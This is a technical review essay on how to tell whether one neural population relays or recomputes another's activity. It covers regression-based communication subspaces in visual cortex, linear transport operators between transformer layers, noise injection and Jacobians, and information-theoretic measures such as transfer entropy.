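Across repeated trials, the earlier copy varies slightly while the ingredients stay the same, so the trials are a natural but uncontrolled test of the first counterfactual question.

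If the ingredients are noisy too, recomputation also gives a positive R². Let s be a fluctuation, also with variance 1, that reaches both areas from upstream, such as noise from the eye. The source is now a = s + n₁. With relay, b = s + n₁ + n₂, so the covariance is 2, the variances are 2 and 3, and R² is 4/6, or 0.67. With recomputation, b = s + n₂, so the covariance is 1, both variances are 2, and R² is 0.25, even though the target receives nothing from the source.

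| | Relay | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Private noise only | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shared noise added | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Shared noise measured and subtracted from both areas | 0.50 | 0 |

When the amount of shared noise is unknown, no threshold for R² can separate relay from recomputation. If the upstream noise had a variance of 4.5 instead of 1, recomputation alone would give an R² of 0.67. The regression weight is also ambiguous. In the second row, the best prediction of b under recomputation is half of a, so the weight is one half. A target that took half its value from the source and half from the image would have the same weight without any shared noise.

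Signals travelling from target to source cause a further problem. If noise begins in the target and the source copies it, then b = n₂ and a = b + n₁, and R² is again 0.5. Wu and Pillow warn that either these signals or common input from a third region could produce the whole fit, so they call the term "communication subspace" misleading. Celotto, Sooter and colleagues (2026) instead use "additive interaction subspace" in *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations*.

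The last row of the table shows the benefit of measuring the common cause. Celotto and colleagues measure variables such as running speed, pupil size or the activity of a third population. They fit the measured variable's effects on the source and the target, then subtract both before relating the two populations. In their simulations, the method found too many dimensions without this step whenever the variable drove both populations. But the correction can't remove the effect of an unrecorded common cause. It also removes shared noise that the target received through the source, which is why relay falls from 0.67 to 0.50 in the table.

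Several findings make it likely that V1 contributes directly to activity in V2. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* (2022) reports that local projections from the upper layers of V1 to the middle layers of V2 make up about 95% of the inputs to V2. The delay between the areas also fits a direct connection, since *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity patterns* reports a sharp peak in their correlation with V1 leading by 2 to 3 milliseconds. The shared fluctuations within V1 that best predicted V2 were not the largest ones, whereas fluctuations caused by cortex-wide changes in excitability probably would be. A more selective input to both areas could still explain the correlation. Xue, Morton and colleagues, who found a low-dimensional subspace between the layers of V1, note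 that nobody knows whether such coordinated activity arises from one population driving another or from a shared source. Silencing one area while recording the other, as in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, is a more direct test of whether one depends on the other.

### What a low rank implies about the route

A low rank fits a common cause as well as it fits a connection. Suppose two upstream signals, the columns of a matrix S, drive two areas that have no connection with each other:

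X = S·P + N

Y = S·Q + M

P and Q describe how the signals affect the neurons in each area, and N and M are independent noise. With enough data, the only covariance between X and Y comes from the two signals. The best linear map therefore has a rank of at most 2, the same as for a direct connection that carries two patterns. The V1 comparison in the macaque study shows that neither the source population nor the method caused the small number of dimensions for V2, but it can't show which of these arrangements did.

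The orientation of the subspace is more informative than its rank. Some researchers divide source activity into potent modes, which affect the target, and null modes, which do not. If a target neuron responds to the sum of two source neurons, a pattern in which both increase is potent, while one in which the first increases and the second decreases by the same amount is null. Kaufman and colleagues found that activity in motor cortex while preparing a movement fell outside the patterns related to muscle activity, so an area can apparently hold a signal without passing it on. Semedo compares the private dimensions of V1 to this finding.

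In a computational model, the modeller sets the connections and can check directly whether an estimated null mode affects the target. Recordings don't allow that check, so a null mode estimated from them is only a pattern that fails to predict the target. *Estimating null and potent modes* also examined V1 and V2, using one session with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons. It compared a random sample of 37 V1 neurons with V2 and with a second random sample of 37 V1 neurons.

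Still, that failure can be evidence about how the target obtained a particular feature. Suppose a decoder finds a feature in both areas, but the direction that represents it in the source lies entirely in the private dimensions. If the source's noise along that direction is large and the recording is long, a simple linear relay should have carried some of this noise into the target. The absence of that noise suggests that the target obtained the feature another way. This evidence is weak when the recording is short, because the regression then misses real dimensions that explain little variance.

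The opposite result, in which the feature's direction lies within the communication subspace, is harder to interpret. V1 may contain both a finished feature and its ingredients, just as the residual stream carries "Michael" and "Jordan" alongside "Michael Jordan". V2 could receive only the ingredients from V1 and recompute the feature from them, even though the two areas do communicate. Noise in the ingredients would then affect the feature in both areas, so the V1 feature would predict the V2 feature, as in the second row of the table.

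Recording the ingredients would help distinguish relay from recomputation. If the regression includes both a and the noise in the ingredients, s, recomputation gives a weight of 1 to s and 0 to a, while relay gives the reverse. This works only if the feature in V1 has some noise of its own.

A subspace found from fluctuations around a fixed stimulus may not carry the signal that distinguishes one stimulus from another, because an area could receive another area's noise through one connection and its information about the stimulus through a different one. Semedo reports that the subspace found from fluctuations also captured a significant part of the activity that varied with the stimulus. The subspace estimated for one grating achieved about 75% of the attainable accuracy for a grating at right angles to it. The patterns that fluctuate together thus overlap with those that carry information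 about the stimulus. Relay would produce this overlap, but common input could also affect the same patterns.

The decline to 75% suggests that the relation between V1 and V2 isn't strictly linear. In simulated data with a fixed linear map, the subspace from one grating worked about equally well for all the others. Wu and Pillow add that interactions can be low-dimensional for each stimulus but high-dimensional across all stimuli if each stimulus uses different dimensions.

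*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (Pal, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) models V1 and V2 with connections in both directions, and gives a case in which the fit doesn't track what the source sends. Within each area, the circuit performs divisive normalization, which scales a neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours. The paper defines communication as how well one area's activity can be predicted linearly from the other's. Without being fitted to the macaque data, the model reproduced the pattern that Semedo and colleagues found, with fewer dimensions between the areas than within V1.

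In this model, stronger feedback from V2 to V1 improved linear prediction between the areas and worsened it within V1, without changing the number of dimensions. An experimenter might therefore mistake stronger feedback for increased signaling from V1 to V2. Stronger input to V1 worsened prediction both within and between areas.

When Pal and colleagues removed normalization from their model, the subspace also had more dimensions. Normalization makes neurons compete, and weakly driven ones lose most of their influence on the fluctuations that the areas share. A small number of predictive dimensions can therefore come from competition within the circuit rather than from a narrow set of connections. The Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) quotes Byron Yu, who co-led the macaque study, on another possible explanation that is compatible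 with the same fit. He suggests that each downstream area could have its own subspace, so an area holding information about colour and motion could send each to a different place.

### Gated connections

So far the danger has been a good prediction without relay. A linear fit can also miss a target that depends heavily on the source, and one way this happens is through a gate, a third variable that controls how strongly the source affects the target. Let x be the source activity, z the gate and y = z·x the target. Suppose x and z are independent and both have an average of zero. Then

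cov(x, y) = E[z·x²] = E[z]·E[x²] = 0

On half the trials y rises with x, and on the other half it falls, so the two trends cancel and linear regression finds no relation. Yet setting x to zero would silence the target completely.

Celotto and colleagues extend reduced-rank regression to cover such cases. Their model predicts the target from the source, the third variable, and products of the two. Each product combines one pattern of source activity with one pattern of the third variable and drives one pattern of target activity. They call these three patterns together a multiplicative interaction channel. In a simulation, one source neuron always drove the target and a second drove it only through a gate. Ordinary reduced-rank regression from the gated neuron explained none of the target's variance, however strong the gated connection was, whereas the extended model recovered it.

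They then applied the method to mice, using recordings of nerve fibres from the prefrontal cortex and of interneurons in the visual cortex. The animal's behavioural state changed which patterns of prefrontal activity were related to the visual neurons, while the patterns on the visual side stayed much the same. A subspace averaged over all states would have hidden this change. But the product terms are still regression terms, so an unrecorded common cause can affect them too.

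### Inherited and emergent activity in a simulated network

In *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, Gozel and Doiron (2024) tested linear prediction where they knew the right answer. They asked whether an area inherits its coordinated activity from another area or generates it locally. Inherited activity corresponds to relay. Locally generated activity is neither relay nor recomputation, because the area produces it through its own internal connections and does not derive it from the original ingredients.

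The simulated network has three layers. The input layer contains 2,500 neurons that fire randomly and independently. It drives a sender layer, which drives a receiver layer, and the receiver sends nothing back. The sender and receiver each have 40,000 excitatory and 10,000 inhibitory neurons on a square grid, and neurons connect mostly to others nearby.

With the standard settings, excitation and inhibition balance and the neurons fire irregularly. Gozel and Doiron upset this balance in one layer at a time. Making the inhibitory connections three times as wide produced patterns with a regular spatial structure. Increasing the decay time of inhibition from 8 to 24 milliseconds produced patterns that spread over the whole layer. Gozel and Doiron could therefore choose the kind of pattern and the layer where it began.

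To see whether the receiver's activity alone would reveal the origin, they measured its number of dimensions as

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one dimension of the activity that the neurons share. If k dimensions have equal variance and the rest have none, D equals k. The receiver's activity was low-dimensional whether it inherited the patterns or generated them, so a recording from the receiver alone couldn't settle the matter.

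Next they sampled 50 neurons from the same region of each layer and used reduced-rank regression to predict the receiver from the sender. Here the origin made a clear difference:

| Change to inhibition | Layer where the patterns began | Average correlation between a sender and a receiver neuron | Linear prediction, compared with the standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | Sender | 0.085 | Better |
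| Wider | Receiver | 0.006 | Worse |
| Slower | Sender | 0.030 | Better |
| Slower | Receiver | 0.005 | Worse |

The number of predictive dimensions rose and fell with the accuracy. Prediction was best when the sender and the receiver had similar numbers of dimensions, and worst when the sender had many more. Even with similar numbers, prediction was poor if the two layers generated different kinds of patterns.

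These results support linear prediction as a test for inherited activity, at least when nothing else drives both areas. Gozel and Doiron found that the poor predictions in the other two cases had different causes. They first tested whether the layer with altered inhibition responded linearly. They drove one half of its inputs at 7 spikes per second and the other half at 3, then swapped the halves and added the two responses. In a linear system, this sum would equal the response to a uniform input of 10 spikes per second. With slow inhibition, the sum for individual neurons differed from their response to the uniform input by an average of only 1.1 spikes per second, compared with 5.3 with wide inhibition.

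A second test gave the receiver the same sender spikes twice and changed only the receiver's starting voltages. With wide inhibition, individual spikes differed between the two runs, but the large-scale patterns were the same. With slow inhibition, the large-scale patterns differed too. The receiver with slow inhibition was chaotic at the scale of the whole population, so its own activity added noise that could not have been predicted from any measurement of the sender.

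The receiver with wide inhibition followed the sender reliably, but in a nonlinear way that the regression couldn't capture. Semedo and colleagues had looked for a similar failure in the macaque data. After subtracting the linear predictions from the V2 activity, they applied a method that detects any kind of statistical dependence and found a remaining nonlinear relation with V1. This relation lay within the dimensions that reduced-rank regression had already identified, so in that case the linear method had underestimated the strength of the dependence but found the right subspace.

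A nonlinear response could also mean that the receiver is computing something new from its input, and neither test distinguishes this from a distorted copy. Poor prediction alone is not evidence that the receiver used a route around the sender. In Gozel and Doiron's network, all of the receiver's external input came from the sender, even when the regression predicted the receiver's activity worst.

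## Linear maps between the layers of a network

The same kind of regression works between the layers of an artificial network. Szablewski and Masiak's Activation Transport Operator is a linear map that predicts a language model's residual stream at a later layer from the stream at an earlier one. They call a feature linearly transported if the map predicts it well; otherwise, they conclude that later layers synthesised it through nonlinear computation. Transport corresponds roughly to relay, while synthesis includes both recomputation and features that the earlier layer did not contain.

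### Fitting and scoring a transport operator

Let v(ℓ) be the stream vector at layer ℓ and one token position. The operator predicts the vector k layers later at the same position:

v̂(ℓ+k) = T·v(ℓ) + b

Here T is a matrix and b is a vector of constants. Szablewski and Masiak fitted T with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. To limit the rank to r, they used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 maps ordered by size, and kept r of those maps.

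They did not score the whole vector. A sparse autoencoder for the later layer supplies a feature direction d, and the score compares the true value d·v(ℓ+k) with the predicted value d·v̂(ℓ+k):

R² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − average)²

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. Scoring single features is sensible because a few directions with large variance can dominate a score for the whole vector. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a model with 768 dimensions in which 8 directions held 95% of the variance. Keeping only those 8 raised the model's perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

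The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, whose stream has 2,304 dimensions, and activations from 250,000 tokens of text. At each layer, Szablewski and Masiak selected about 5% of the 16,384 dictionary features, preferring those that respond to a narrow range of tokens and strongly affect the output. They scored each feature only on tokens where it was active, so the map had to predict how strongly it was active, not just whether it was. They also excluded features with an R² below −1, so the results omit the worst failures.

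Linear maps from one and four layers earlier predicted many layer-10 features with an R² above 0.95. Fewer features reached that level as the distance grew. Features in later layers were harder to predict even over short distances. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that the stream has room for new features in early layers, whereas later layers delete old information and favour newly synthesised features.

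One result doesn't fit this account. For features at layer 21, the average R² was lowest when the source was 10 layers earlier and rose again for sources further back. A feature that travels linearly along one token position has to pass through the nearer layer too, so that layer should predict it at least as well as a more distant one does. The maps from distant layers may be using other information, such as the identity of the token, which is easiest to read near the start of the network.

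### The ceiling on linear prediction

To find the best score that any linear map could reach, Szablewski and Masiak used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the direction in the earlier layer and the direction in the later layer whose values are most strongly correlated. It then finds the next most correlated pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂, … and the stream has n dimensions, the ceiling for a map of rank r is

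ceiling(r) = (ρ₁² + … + ρᵣ²) / n

This formula applies after whitening, a rescaling that gives every direction in the later layer the same variance. Transport efficiency is the operator's own R² in the whitened space divided by the ceiling. The effective dimension of the linear relation is

D = (Σρ²)² / Σρ⁴

which is the formula that Gozel and Doiron applied to their simulated brain areas, with squared correlations in place of variances. Suppose a stream has four dimensions with squared correlations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The ceiling is 0.45 at rank 2 and 0.5 at full rank, and D is 2.4.

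Szablewski and Masiak report these effective dimensions for predictions of layer 10:

| Layers between source and target | Effective dimension | Share of the 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,198 | 95% |
| 7 | 1,453 | 63% |
| 10 | 1,291 | 56% |

Efficiency rose almost steadily with rank for the neighbouring layer and came close to 1 near full rank. At distances of 7 and 10, it levelled off early and at lower values.

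The effective dimension depends on how evenly the correlations are spread, not on how strong they are, so the table does not show the share of the stream that each layer relays. If every squared correlation were 0.01, D would be the full 2,304, even though no linear map could explain more than 1% of the whitened variance.

Efficiency has a different weakness, which is that a shortfall at full rank is not evidence of nonlinear computation. Ordinary regression at full rank reaches the ceiling exactly on the data used to fit it, however weak the relation between the layers, so any shortfall comes from the ridge penalty or from poor performance on new tokens. At lower ranks, part of the shortfall may arise because the operator keeps the largest terms of T, whereas reduced-rank regression keeps the most predictive ones.

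### Inserting the predicted vector

Szablewski and Masiak also tested the maps inside the model. They ran 100 sequences of 256 tokens, replaced the later vector with the predicted one at five random positions, and measured perplexity. For comparison, they set the vectors at those positions to zero. When the layers were fewer than five apart, the predicted vectors raised perplexity by less than 1.2% as much as the zeros did. When the layers were ten apart, the figure was 7.1%. When they replaced the vectors at every position, the figure was at most 13.5%.

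This kind of test is worth doing because a map can look accurate and still be useless to the rest of the network. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from image models. A random operator matched the effect of a hue change better than a correctly fitted operator did, as measured by a geometric score, but it destroyed the network's later behaviour.

The insertion test can't show whether the model relayed a feature or recomputed it, because the predicted vector overwrites whatever the model produced at that position and the later layers work equally well with it in either case. A low perplexity shows that the map preserved what later layers need. The baseline is also generous, since a vector of zeros does severe damage, and even a small share of that damage may matter.

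### How linear are transformer layers?

The case for transport would be stronger if trained layers were nearly linear. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted the best linear map between the streams of neighbouring layers in models such as GPT, LLaMA and OPT. The R² for the whole vector was about 0.99.

Most of that figure comes from the skip connection. Suppose a layer adds a vector that is one tenth as long as the stream and can't be predicted from it. A map that predicts no change still has an R² of 1/1.01, or 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed this effect. They found that the layers' writes were small compared with the stream, and that the score fell considerably when they subtracted the earlier stream and predicted only what the layer had added.

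Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, directly measured the writes of MLP layers in three small 12-layer models. The best linear map from an MLP's input to its output had an R² of 0.996 in GPT-2's third layer and 0.22 in its ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2, but its R² varies across layers in a very different pattern. In the second layer, R² was 0.95 in GPT-2 and 0.45 in Pythia. Each layer therefore acquires its linearity in training. Adding products of input features to the maps raised R² by less than 0.01 in most layers, so simple gating doesn't account for the remaining variance.

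Other measurements vary just as much. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that a linear map failed to explain 30 to 60% of the variance in the nonlinear part of BERT, an older language model. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) describes individual middle layers as nearly linear, whereas the middle MLPs were the least linear that Whipp found in GPT-2. The fitting method can also affect the result. For one GPT-2 layer, Whipp got an R² of 0.25 after training a linear map for 3,000 steps of gradient descent, while the exact solution gave 0.95. Transport operators can avoid this error because they are fitted with ridge regression, which has an exact solution.

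Even an accurate linear fit may hold only for the activations the network normally produces. *Variance Is Not Importance* replaced the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map, which raised perplexity by only 1.71. When it replaced five blocks in sequence, the R² of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs to the next block.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the stream is additive but not linear. Adding a vector at layer 5 also changes what layers 6 to 20 write, in ways that the sum of writes doesn't predict. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses "linear" in another sense, for a linear map that describes the model's computation on one input. None of these results gives a single map that stays valid when someone changes the earlier copy, and the difference between relay and recomputation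 depends on what happens after that change.

### Good predictions without relay

Two layers can agree on a feature because both derive it from the same token. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared the stream at the end of 38,000 prompts with the stream produced by single tokens in isolation. The two were very similar at all depths, and the prompt's last token was often nearly the closest match. They estimate that 35 to 45% of the features in a widely used set of GPT-2 dictionaries mainly reconstruct common single tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that 30 to 78% of its top-ranked features depended heavily on a few tokens.

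Szablewski and Masiak favor features that are active on a narrow range of tokens, which makes this common cause more likely in their data. Scoring only the tokens where a feature is active helps, but the feature may still be stronger on some of those tokens than on others, and a map could predict that difference from the token's identity.

Dooms and Wilhelm give their dictionaries a lookup table with one vector per token, so that the features only have to account for the rest. Similarly, a useful control for transport operators would be to subtract each token's average vector from both layers and fit the map to what remains, much as neuroscientists subtract the average response to each grating. The remaining variation would come from the surrounding text, but that text is also available to both layers.

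Szablewski and Masiak point out a related limitation. If a later feature is a weighted sum of several earlier features, the operator predicts it perfectly, even though the sum is new. They conclude that they underestimate the number of synthesised features.

In all four example networks, the raw bits predict B with an R² of 2/3, and A predicts it with an R² of 1. A map that can use x1, x2 and A together gives A a weight of 1 and the bits a weight of 0. These are the true weights for the relay network, but the recompute network yields the same fitted weights. Inserting the predicted B would change nothing in any of the four networks, because the prediction is always right.

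*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear map with a constant from one selected layer to the next, assumes that the predictable part of the later layer was carried forward, and trains the later dictionary only on the remainder. In the recompute network, the remainder of B is zero, so the later dictionary would have no feature for something the later layer had just computed.

ReSAE is still useful for its main purpose, replacing several layers at once with dictionary reconstructions. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing the layers in sequence raised the prediction loss by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary dictionaries and by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAE, depending on the spacing of the layers. Removing the predictable information makes the dictionaries less redundant, whether the model relayed that information or recomputed it.

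### Relay without good predictions

The opposite error occurs when a later layer reads the earlier copy and writes a nonlinear function of it. Suppose a feature's strength at layer 5 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Layer 14 reads it and writes 1 if the strength is above 0.9, and 0 otherwise. The new value depends only on the old one, but the best linear prediction has an R² of only 0.27, so a transport operator would count this refresh as synthesis.

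A linear map can also predict a feature poorly when the feature was relayed from another token position. In "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head carries the basketball association from "Jordan" to the last position. A map whose only input is the earlier stream at "plays" can't predict the association well, because the earlier copy is at a different token. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that pairing each position only with itself may miss such routes, and they plan to try other pairings, such as with the positions that attention heads read from. A low R² from a single position is therefore weak evidence of recomputation.

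### Variation without private noise

The brain studies could use the source area's private noise as a tracer, but an ordinary forward pass has no such noise. Whipp notes that a trained model in evaluation mode is deterministic, so the same prompt always gives the same activations. (The randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from sampling tokens after the pass.) Subtracting the average response to each prompt, as the brain studies did, would therefore make every entry in both data matrices zero.

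The only remaining variation is between inputs, and it changes both the earlier copy and the information from which a later layer could recompute it. The early layer's mistakes are the closest natural substitute for private noise. If a feature for French text wrongly responds to certain Italian sentences at layer 5, the same mistakes at layer 20 would favour relay over recomputation, though Italian words might also mislead two separate computations in the same way.

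### Injecting noise

A researcher can supply the missing noise artificially by running one prompt many times and adding a different random number ε to the earlier copy in each run, without changing the inputs it was computed from. The researcher then regresses the later feature on ε. Because ε is generated randomly, it has no common cause with anything in the network, so any relation between ε and the later feature must be an effect of the injection.

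This separates the four example networks. Let A be the original value of the early feature, and let ε be small and equally likely to be positive or negative:

| Network | B after the injection | Slope of B on ε when x1 = x2 = 1 | Slope for other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | A + ε | 1 | 1 |
| Recompute | A | 0 | 0 |
| Either-route | A + ε if ε is positive, otherwise A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both-routes | A·(1 + ε) | 1 | 0 |

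The either-route network takes the larger of two values, so raising the copy raises B, but lowering the copy has no effect. A plot of B against ε would show this bend, which the average slope of 1/2 hides. The both-routes network looks like relay whenever the feature is present, so the experiment has to include inputs that lack the feature.

These slopes show whether B follows the earlier copy when the ingredients stay fixed, which is the first counterfactual question. To answer the second, the researcher would add noise to x1 and x2 after the early layer has computed A.

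In a real transformer, the noise has to lie along the feature's direction, because equal noise in all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would put only about 0.04% of its variance there. The researcher should also measure the later layer's output, not only the residual stream after it, because noise added at layer 5 could still be present along the same direction at layer 20 even if no layer had read it. For a single feature, two runs with different values would be enough. Random noise is more useful for many features, because the researcher can add independent noise to all of them at once and use the regression to separate their effects.

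Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, used a more drastic version. They replaced all activations in a layer with independent random values and measured the mutual information between those values and the next layer's activations. Mutual information ordinarily measures correlation, but here all of it must come from the injected noise. Their networks were tiny (the larger had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons), yet they used ten million samples for each measurement. Replacing all the activations also creates combinations that no normal input produces, so the result describes what the connections can transmit, which may differ from what they transmit on normal inputs.

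### From noise to derivatives

As the noise shrinks toward zero, the slope approaches a derivative, the rate at which the later feature changes with the earlier copy. The table of all such derivatives between two vectors is a Jacobian matrix, which a computer can calculate without injecting noise. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the least-squares slope equals the average Jacobian if the inputs to a smooth function follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

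The theorem explains why regression on injected Gaussian noise measures a causal effect when regression on ordinary activations may not. In normal runs of the recompute network, A changes only when the bits change, so regression gives A a weight of 1 even though the derivative of B with respect to A is 0. Real activations are also not Gaussian. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) notes that they have heavy tails and that a few are vastly larger than the rest.

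Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses average Jacobians on large models. Its Jacobian lens averages the derivative of the final layer with respect to an earlier layer over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later token positions. The lens then uses this average to list the words that an activation disposes the model to produce. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) stresses that the map comes from the model's own response to small changes rather than from fitting a decoding target. A similar derivative between two intermediate layers would show whether a later feature responds to an earlier copy.

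Ostrow and colleagues warn that an average Jacobian may not resemble the Jacobian for any single input. In the both-routes network, the slope is 1 for one input and 0 for the other three, so the average is 1/4, which is not the slope for any input. Their analysis also shows that averaging favours directions that have the same effect in every context and at every later position. A later layer that relays a feature with opposite signs in two kinds of text could have an average derivative of zero, just as a gated connection between brain areas can disappear from a linear fit. Researchers should therefore examine the derivatives for single inputs before averaging them.

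Small changes can also fail to detect relay. If a later layer rounds the earlier copy to the nearest whole number, adding noise of 0.1 to a copy with value 1 doesn't affect the later feature, so the slope is 0, as it is for recomputation. But changing the copy from 1 to 0 would change the later feature too.

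## Directed connectivity and information measures

Neuroscientists often have only recordings of several brain areas over time, without the internal access needed to inject noise or the equations needed to compute a derivative. Many therefore infer a directed influence from one area to another when activity in the first helps predict what the second does a moment later. Some later methods also try to separate information that an area passes on from information that it changes, which is close to the difference between relay and recomputation.

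### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Granger causality, which comes from economics, compares two linear predictions of a signal Y. The first uses only Y's own past, and the second also uses the past of another signal, X. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the two predictions, the influence of X on Y is

F(X→Y) = ln( var(e₁) / var(e₂) )

F is zero if X's past adds nothing. Transfer entropy replaces linear prediction with mutual information, so it also detects nonlinear dependence:

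TE(X→Y) = I(X's past; Y's present | Y's past)

The transfer entropy from X to Y is the number of bits that X's past adds about Y's present once Y's past is known. For Gaussian signals, it equals F/(2·ln 2) bits, where F is the Granger causality from X to Y.

Suppose x takes a new random value with variance 1 at each time step, and Y relays it one step later with added noise of variance 1, so y(t) = x(t−1) + n(t). Y's own past does not help predict y(t). The prediction error has a variance of 2 without x's past and 1 with it, so F is 0.69 and the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits. Both measures are zero from Y to x, so they correctly identify the direction of flow.

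Now suppose that X and Y don't communicate, and that an upstream signal z reaches Y one step later than it reaches X:

x(t) = z(t−1) + m(t)

y(t) = z(t−2) + n(t)

The best prediction of y(t) from x(t−1) reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.5. This gives an F of 0.29 and a transfer entropy of 0.21 bits, and both are still zero from Y to X. A late recomputation thus looks like a weaker relay. If the researcher has also recorded z, conditioning on its past too reduces the transfer entropy to zero. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) discusses this conditional version under the name causation entropy. It also removes indirect influence, as in a chain from X to Z to Y. If Z simply repeats what X sent, the causation entropy from X to Y is zero even though Y's value still comes from X.

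The larger Granger influence can run opposite to the direction a message travels, even when everything that two parties send is recorded perfectly. Venkatesh and colleagues give an example from communications engineering. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy channel, Bob returns his current estimate over a noiseless channel, and Alice sends back the error in that estimate. The exchange repeats until Bob's estimate is accurate. Alice's past signals predict Bob's only imperfectly because of the noise, while Bob's past signals predict Alice's perfectly. The Granger influence is therefore infinite from Bob to Alice and finite from Alice to Bob, although the message travels from Alice to Bob. Granger causality measures how much one signal helps to predict another, without identifying what information the influence carries.

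### Time lags between visual areas

The visual areas V1 and V2 send signals to each other, and the dominant direction can change within a second. In *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity patterns*, Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022) tracked these changes with canonical correlation analysis, the method that set the upper bound for transport operators, which finds the most strongly correlated patterns in the two areas. They compared V1 activity in one time window with V2 activity in an earlier or later window. A higher correlation with later V2 windows means V1 leads.

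The sharp peak with V1 leading by 2 to 3 milliseconds, mentioned earlier, appeared soon after a grating came on. In an example session, a broad peak with V2 leading by about 15 milliseconds followed once the grating had disappeared. In awake monkeys, V1 led the higher area V4 by about 25 milliseconds early in the response, and V4 led later. The researchers summarised the balance as

feedforward ratio = (P − N) / (P + N)

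where P is the area under the correlation curve when V1 leads and N is the area when it lags. Between V1 and V4, the ratio went from 0.088 to −0.038. The shift occurred in every session, but it was small: a ratio of 0.088 means that 54% of the area lies on the side where V1 leads.

Two controls support the inference that V1 drove V2 early in the response. When Semedo and colleagues paired V1 activity from one trial with V2 activity from another, the early lead disappeared, so it didn't arise merely because V2 starts responding later. The sharp early peak also disappeared when they recorded V1 and V2 neurons that respond to different parts of the visual field, as expected if it depends on feedforward connections, which link matching locations. The evidence for direct feedback is weaker, because the shift towards V2 leading persisted in these mismatched recordings. The researchers suggest that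 the shift may involve longer routes or shared feedback from more distant areas.

The patterns changed along with the direction. The patterns that best linked V1 and V2 just after the grating appeared captured only 36% of the attainable correlation after it disappeared. The V1 activity that best predicts V2 is therefore largely different from the V1 activity that V2 best predicts, and a subspace fitted to a whole trial would mix the two.

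A correlation curve also mixes signals that travel in both directions at the same time. DLAG (Delayed Latents Across Groups), a method that Gokcen and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to separate them by giving each shared signal its own delay:

first area at time t = Σ cⱼ·sⱼ(t) + private signals + noise

second area at time t = Σ dⱼ·sⱼ(t − Dⱼ) + private signals + noise

Each sⱼ is a hidden signal that varies smoothly over time, and cⱼ and dⱼ are the patterns in which it appears in the two areas. If the delay Dⱼ is positive, the signal appears in the first area before the second, and if Dⱼ is negative, it appears in the second area before the first. The fit estimates the signals, patterns and delays together, so it can find a feedforward and a feedback signal in the same stretch of data. But the equations describe a hidden source that drives both areas, so they fit equally well whether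 the first area relays the signal to the second or a third area sends it to both and reaches the second later.

### Copying and combining

A correct arrow from X to Y would still leave open what Y did with the information. James and colleagues show that transfer entropy doesn't settle this. In their first counterexample, X is a new random bit at each step, and Y follows the rule

Y(t) = X(t−1) XOR Y(t−1)

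where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, exactly as it would be if Y copied X. Yet X's past alone provides no information about Y's present, and neither does Y's past alone. The bit comes from the two together, so James and colleagues argue that it is wrong to describe it as flowing from X. In their second example, a third series Z is the XOR of the previous values of X and Y. The transfer entropy from each of them to Z is zero, although together they determine Z completely.

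Partial information decomposition separates these cases by dividing what two sources provide about a target into four parts:

I(target; source 1, source 2) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either source provides. U₁ and U₂ are unique to one source, and S is synergistic information, which is available only from both together. In these terms,

I(target; source 1) = R + U₁

I(target; source 1 | source 2) = U₁ + S

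Conditioning on the second source therefore removes redundant information but adds synergistic information. Transfer entropy is a conditional information of this kind, with the sender's past and the receiver's past as the sources.

Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, use partial information decomposition to split transfer entropy in two. The unique part is state-independent transfer, in which the source has the same influence whatever state the receiver was in, and the synergistic part is state-dependent transfer. In their example, the source is a random bit, and the receiver copies it if the receiver's own last value was 0. If that value was 1, the receiver takes the opposite of the source's bit with probability d and copies it otherwise.

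| d | Transfer entropy | State-independent part | State-dependent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always copies) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 1 (XOR) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

They also analysed recordings of the heart rate and breathing of a patient with sleep apnoea. Almost all the transfer between the two signals was state-dependent, whereas a simple relay would produce state-independent transfer. Heart rate had the most influence on breathing when chest volume was low, and very little when the volume was near its average.

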